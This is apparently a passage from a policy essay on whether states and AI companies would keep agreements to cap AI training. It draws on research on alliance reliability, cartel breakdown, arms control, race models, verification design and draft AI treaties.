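The earliest counts treated an alliance as honoured only if the ally joined the war, which happened about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each treaty required. Many treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and some don't oblige anyone to fight. Leeds and colleagues found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time when judged by their exact terms.

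Later estimates of how often states honour their alliance commitments in war are lower. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and put the rate at 50 per cent. The most recent count, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over two hundred years. Reliability was lower after 1945, but a few closely related cases explain the low figure for alliances with many members.

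All these figures leave out alliances that were never attacked, including, as Storm (2023) points out in *Measuring alliance reliability*, those that successfully deterred war. Suppose 80 out of 100 alliances deter every attack, and allies honour ten of the other 20. Measured reliability would be 50 per cent, although only ten of the 100 alliances had failed.

An ally that fails to show up is also easy to notice. A training cap requires restraint every day, and a party can break it in secret, so neither the 75 nor the 50 per cent figure is a good forecast for an AI agreement. Evidence on which states break their promises, and when, is more useful.

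In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds argues that states rarely sign alliances they expect to break, so violations should occur when circumstances have changed since signing or when a state has little to lose by reneging. In data from 1816 to 1944, states were more likely to break a commitment after their power or their policymaking process had changed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more commitments. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the finding about democracies, attributing reliability to a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to renege rather than to its domestic institutions.

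The United States and China are both major powers, which as a group are less reliable at keeping agreements, regardless of how democracy affects reliability. AI could also change their relative power much faster than factories and populations did in earlier shifts.

### New leaders

A change of leader can threaten an existing agreement, but it can also make a new one possible. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) identifies about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that political upheaval in one state makes agreements more likely, even if the new leader is no friendlier, because rivals become less sure what to expect from that state.

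In an example with invented numbers, a state gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats unnoticed. Inspections cost 2 and reduce the loss from cheating to 2. If the state is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, it expects to lose 2.8 even with inspections, so it refuses the agreement. If a new government takes over and the state lowers that estimate to 60 per cent, it expects to lose 8 without inspections but gain 0.8 with them. A closely monitored agreement is then worth trying, even though the state still thinks the rival will probably cheat.

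Vaynman calls this path "risking". On the other path, "hedging", states that used to trust each other become less certain and replace an informal understanding with a written agreement and light checks, such as exchanging reports. She begins with the INF Treaty. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy.

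If she is right, the United States and China would need intrusive monitoring for any limit on AI, because each expects the other to seek an advantage. Two friendly governments could start with much less monitoring. Her theory explains when states sign agreements and how closely they monitor them, but not how long the agreements last. Uncertainty about a new leader allows the two sides to sign, but one of them may later learn that this leader is no better than the old one.

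An AI company can also change direction when it replaces its chief executive or nearly runs out of money. The best evidence on agreements between companies comes from cartels.

### How cartels end

Cartels are illegal, so their members can't enforce agreements in court. Most voluntary AI commitments also have to work without the courts. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Almost 80 per cent ended through antitrust action, and about a sixth broke up before the authorities intervened. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases.

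These cartels may not be typical. Most estimates in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* imply that authorities uncover only 10 to 33 per cent of cartels, and a cartel that collapses within months is especially likely to escape notice. *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a broader review by Levenstein and Suslow (2006), puts the average life at about five years, though many of the cartels it covers ended within a year and some lasted decades.

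Cartel members sometimes bring about the antitrust action that ends their cartel. American and European authorities offer leniency to the first firm that confesses, so a member can confess to end a cartel that is no longer profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about its methionine cartel, which a large competitor had refused to join and which no longer had much effect on prices. It did not mention another of its cartels, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

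Competition from outsiders has ended cartels more often than cheating has. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel's members had decided to give up. Cartels that ended this way lasted 6.4 years on average. An AI cap would be vulnerable in the same way if a developer outside it could buy enough chips. Even an honest member might want to leave if holding back meant letting the outsider take the lead.

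Cartels also fail when members cannot agree on how to adjust their deal to new conditions. A third of the 81 cartels had arranged in advance to compensate members when sales did not match the agreed shares, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. Levenstein and Suslow conclude, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Punishment may not be the cause, because a cartel with many cheats has more occasions to punish and would probably have been in trouble anyway. The finding is still a reason not to rely on retaliation alone.

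In these international cartels, members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Market interest rates made no difference, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more common when real interest rates were high. An AI developer might be impatient because it needs an impressive new model before its next round of funding. It would then care less about the long-term value of a cap than a rival with years of cash would.

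Cartels are an optimistic comparison in one important respect. A company that secretly undercuts its partners normally earns extra money only for some months, until they can undercut it in return, whereas an AI developer that broke a cap might believe it could win the whole industry for good.

### A very large prize

The effect of such a prize depends on how dangerous the parties think the race is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure, but if the multiple is one, two states that advance at the same speed end up no more secure than before. The formula also leaves out the danger of an accident. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that when countries take the danger into account, self-interest could lead them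 to a moratorium.

The game in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes both the prize and the danger. Two governments decide at a public review date whether to pause or advance. A government that advances is committed until the round ends. Its rival can respond if it discovers the breakout in time, but a breakout discovered too late is final.

The table uses invented numbers in a simplified version of this game. Sole control of the technology is worth 100, and each state has an even chance of winning an open race. Advancing reduces a state's payoff by 5. If both pause, each gets half the value, minus 2. A catastrophe reduces the technology's value to zero. In the low-danger column, the probability of catastrophe is 4 per cent if one state advances and 5 per cent if both do. In the high-danger column, the figures are 25 and 30 per cent.

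| Value to one state | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 48 | 48 |
| Both race | 42.5 | 30 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 91 | 70 |
| Gain from cooperating instead of racing | 5.5 | 18 |
| Chance of timely detection needed to deter a breakout | 89% | 55% |

The last row assumes that timely detection turns a breakout into an open race. A state then complies when the chance of timely detection is at least (T − C)/(T − R), where T is the value to it of a successful breakout, C the value of a joint pause and R the value of a race.

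*Agreements Have a Clock* notes that the gain from cooperation limits what a country will pay for verification. So a government that thinks the danger is low needs almost perfect checks but will pay only 5.5 for them, while one that thinks the danger is high can accept weaker checks and will pay up to 18. Two governments may fail to agree on inspections because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is, even if neither plans to cheat.

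C has to detect a violation early enough to respond. If C has a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing A's four-month run, it has a 59 per cent chance of noticing before the run ends. But if C needs two months to respond, only the first two months count, and the chance falls to 36 per cent, which is too low for either column. C could raise it by checking more often or by preparing its response in advance.

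The party that is behind may be the most tempted to cheat. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved players forward faster, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, and in this one the risk fell only on the player who took it, not on everyone. Still, an agreement that freezes a large gap in capability gives the weaker party a reason to evade the agreement.

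### When knowing more makes a race worse

Inspections let parties see whether others are complying, but they may also show how close a rival is to winning. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, or even their own.

In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its progress is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

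Suppose two teams each know both skill levels. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by being less careful. With skills spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

If neither team knows either team's skill level, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. Cutting a few precautions is less attractive when a team can't tell whether doing so would make it the winner. If skills range from 0 to 2 instead, uninformed teams take every precaution, while informed teams still have a 42 per cent chance of disaster on average.

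Information increases the danger only in some cases. If the lead is at least e, an informed leader takes every precaution because it knows nobody can catch up. Information is most dangerous when the teams are nearly level and dislike each other. The teams in this model also have no agreement, so an inspector would have no promises to check.

Later models, which treat time differently, give a more mixed answer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that approach a safety threshold while facing a common risk of disaster. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to sustain a slower pace. This fits the theory of repeated games, because a company that holds back wants to know that its rival is doing the same.

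*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that verification helps early in a race but can be dangerous near the end. While neither side is close to a usable system, good information can stop both from taking reckless risks. But if the slower side learns that its rival is about to succeed, it may deploy an unsafe system first rather than lose everything.

These findings are compatible because parties need to know whether others are keeping the agreement, but knowing exactly how close the race is can be dangerous. Secrecy is a poor solution, though. *AI race*, a summary on an effective altruism forum, warns that if teams come to believe ignorance is safer, they may adopt a culture of secrecy that makes it harder to build trust.

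### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed that pledge because of what its rivals might do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

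Anthropic made the original pledge alone and changed it openly, so it did not defect from an agreement. But the change shows that an unconditional promise may be worth little when keeping it would let a rival win. The new policy follows the same reasoning as the model of the two teams, in which a company can be careful when it has a large lead but not when the race is close.

A commitment to pause only if the developer has a significant lead would work badly as a rule for the whole industry. At most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others, and in a close race none does, so no company would have to pause when the race was tightest. Outsiders would also struggle to judge whether the condition had been met, because a company knows its own best internal model but can only estimate its rivals'.

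A company's promise to pause can depend on what its rivals do instead of on how far behind they are. Company A could promise to pause if companies B and C also pause and let an inspector confirm it. Such a promise can bind every company in a close race without requiring any of them to stop alone. However, it needs verification, whereas a company can apply Anthropic's condition using its own estimate of its lead. A promise that depends on rivals' actions may also need clearance under competition law.

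### Declaring side agreements

When a promise depends on others, each party needs to know what the others have promised. In 1971 India attacked Pakistan, which belonged to SEATO, an alliance with the United States. Storm explains that the American promise in SEATO covered only communist aggression, so it did not apply. But a separate 1959 agreement did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence, so anyone who read only the SEATO treaty would have misjudged the American commitment.

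A, B and C could each sign a list of every agreement, written or oral, that affects how much they can train or how they interpret the cap. The trusted auditor suggested earlier could read any contract that contains trade secrets. The list should include chip rentals and promises to supply chips, since these determine how quickly a party could exceed the cap.

A and B could leave their letter off the list. The declaration would still help, because they could no longer claim they had thought the letter was harmless or irrelevant. The agreement could also copy the leniency that competition authorities offer. If the first party to reveal a forbidden side agreement escaped punishment, A and B would each have to worry that the other might confess.

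After the United States began offering cartel members automatic amnesty in 1993, applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. This increase does not prove that amnesty breaks up cartels, and Levenstein and Suslow found no significant effect from the stronger policy in their study of American price-fixing cases. An amnesty for side letters would probably work best when A and B had already fallen out.

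### What inspectors should report

Having inspectors report only whether a party complies would avoid much of the danger in the two-team model. C would learn that A had kept to the cap, but not how good A's AI model was or how close the two companies were in capability.

A yes-or-no report can also leave out too much. A party could stay below the compute cap and still move far ahead by training more efficiently, and Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that such hidden progress would make others less willing to hold back. The inspector could therefore also report, for example, whether a model had reached an agreed threshold on a test for dangerous abilities. C would then learn that A's model had reached the threshold, but not how A had achieved it.

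That answer could start the final sprint described in *Strategic Preemption*. The parties should therefore decide in advance what happens when one of them crosses the line. They might all stop training while they examine the model, or the developer might have to share its benefits. Without such a rule, C would have to guess what A would do after the alarming news.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining verification with sharing the prize. In the low-danger column of the earlier table, suppose the winner must give the loser 30 of the 100. A successful breakout is then worth about 62 instead of 91, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter it falls from 89 to about 72 per cent. But it would be difficult to make the winner hand over a share. A company might have to obey a court, but a state with a decisive military advantage could ignore its promise.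 Sharing would need to start before anyone had won, perhaps with joint ownership or with computing power that no party controlled alone.

### Responding in steps

If the only punishment is to end the agreement, the parties may ignore small violations or overreact to mistakes. Cartels with compensation schemes could instead make a violator compensate the other members. AI developers could agree that a party that exceeds a cap on the size of training runs by 2 per cent must reduce its next run by 4 per cent. The party would gain little from the excess, and nobody would have to prove that the violation was deliberate.

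To deter larger violations, each party could deposit money that it would lose if an inspector caught it violating the agreement. But with the low-danger figures and a 50 per cent chance of timely detection, the deposit would have to be worth 37.5, more than three-quarters of the value of the joint pause. A company might be unable to raise that much, and a party that expected to win outright might not care about losing it.

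Steps also take time. If A is already two months into a run three times the size of the cap, C shouldn't spend another two months on warnings. The agreement could require A to stop the chips as soon as an inspector finds strong evidence, while the parties argue about the explanation. If A refused, the others could drop the cap at once.

Whether a party expects to be punished for cheating depends partly on who has to impose the punishment. A government that profits from selling chips may hesitate to cut off a customer, as American companies' investments in the Gulf suggest. A rule that suspends deliveries automatically until the members vote to resume them would reduce what a cheater gains from that hesitation. It would also make false alarms more harmful, so a suspension should require stronger evidence than a warning.

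### Leaving with notice

A party that can leave openly has less reason to cheat, but the notice period has to be long enough for the others to prepare. In the running example, a run at three times the cap takes A 116 days. If A must give six months' notice and obey the cap until the period ends, the others have almost ten months before A finishes that run.

Ten months' notice may still be too short if C has cancelled its chip orders and needs a year to rebuild. C could keep some spare capacity under inspection, or the parties could limit how many chips anyone installs during the notice period. Inspections should continue until that period ends, because a party that has announced its departure has little left to lose by starting restricted work early.

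A notice period also gives some protection against a sudden change of leader. A new president or chief executive could announce a withdrawal on the first day in office but couldn't lawfully train above the cap for another six months. In that time, colleagues, legislators or shareholders might object.

The notice period for withdrawal shouldn't be so long that nobody believes a party would observe it. A state that thinks its survival is at stake will not wait five years to leave. The stronger its reasons to leave, the more attractive secret cheating becomes compared with waiting, unless verification is good enough to catch it.

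### Bringing in outsiders

In the vitamin B6 cartel, members held back while a large producer stayed outside. An AI agreement could avoid this by taking effect only once the main developers had joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. But too strict a condition can block an agreement. The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years some still have not.

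Members can also make staying outside less attractive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in ozone-depleting chemicals, which gave countries a reason to join. More than a third of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied tried to keep out new competitors, for example by refusing to license technology. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply advanced chips to outsiders, since only a few companies make them. They could also offer newcomers computing power for permitted uses if they accept inspections first.

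An entry condition should cover what a newcomer has already done. If a newcomer, D, trained a model at five times the cap and then joined, it would keep its lead while the other members stayed under the cap. The members could require D to limit its use of that model or to give their inspectors access to it. D might then prefer to stay outside, so the members would need to decide how much of its lead to tolerate.

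### Draft treaties

Published proposals for AI treaties address some of these problems much more fully than others. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training, track chips and restrict research that could make the limits harder to verify.

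The institute's draft treaty has the strictest terms for leaving. A member must give a year's notice and help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous systems afterwards. Responses to a violation begin with measures such as sanctions and can end in sabotage or military force, including against states that never joined. These terms directly address breakout and outsiders, but they require members to threaten war. A nuclear-armed state might doubt that members would carry out the threat, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

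*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, proposes a more flexible treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold under strict oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. Governments may find this easier to sign than a fixed ban because it restricts them less while models seem safe. But members would have to trust the institutes' judgement when they would give up the most by pausing, and each institute would belong to a government with a stake in the decision.

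*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a joint international laboratory alongside its system of limits. This is a form of prize-sharing, because a member could hope to benefit from advanced AI without winning a race. The laboratory would also concentrate valuable secrets in one place, and a member that withdrew might take some with it.

All three understandably pay much more attention to hidden training runs than to private deals between members, since an illegal run is the more immediate danger. But a member could follow every rule at its own data centres while promising another member chips, money or protection if the treaty collapsed. A duty to declare such promises would be easy to add, even if inspectors could not always enforce it.

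### Relying on a lead instead

Some of these difficulties would disappear if one country had a lead large and secure enough not to need a treaty. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strict export controls on chips and very strong protection of model weights preserve the American lead. The US government could then, at least in the short term, regulate its own developers without fearing that others would overtake them.

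The race model supports part of this argument, since in it a leader that nobody can catch has no reason to skimp on safety. Unlike an agreement between companies, domestic law can also bind every developer in the country, including new ones, and let them slow down without forming a cartel.

The lead has to last, however. Suppose the United States has ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the lowest estimate mentioned earlier. The rival could then match today's best American model in about two years. At sixfold a year, it would need about fifteen months. The United States would have better models by then, but if today's model were dangerous, the rival would have a dangerous model too. The rival could also get the model sooner by stealing its weights.

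If China's government expected a secure American lead to mean permanent defeat, it might choose sabotage or a crash programme over waiting. In the experiment, players who fell behind took more risks. Export controls could therefore delay a rival while making it less willing to cooperate later. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.
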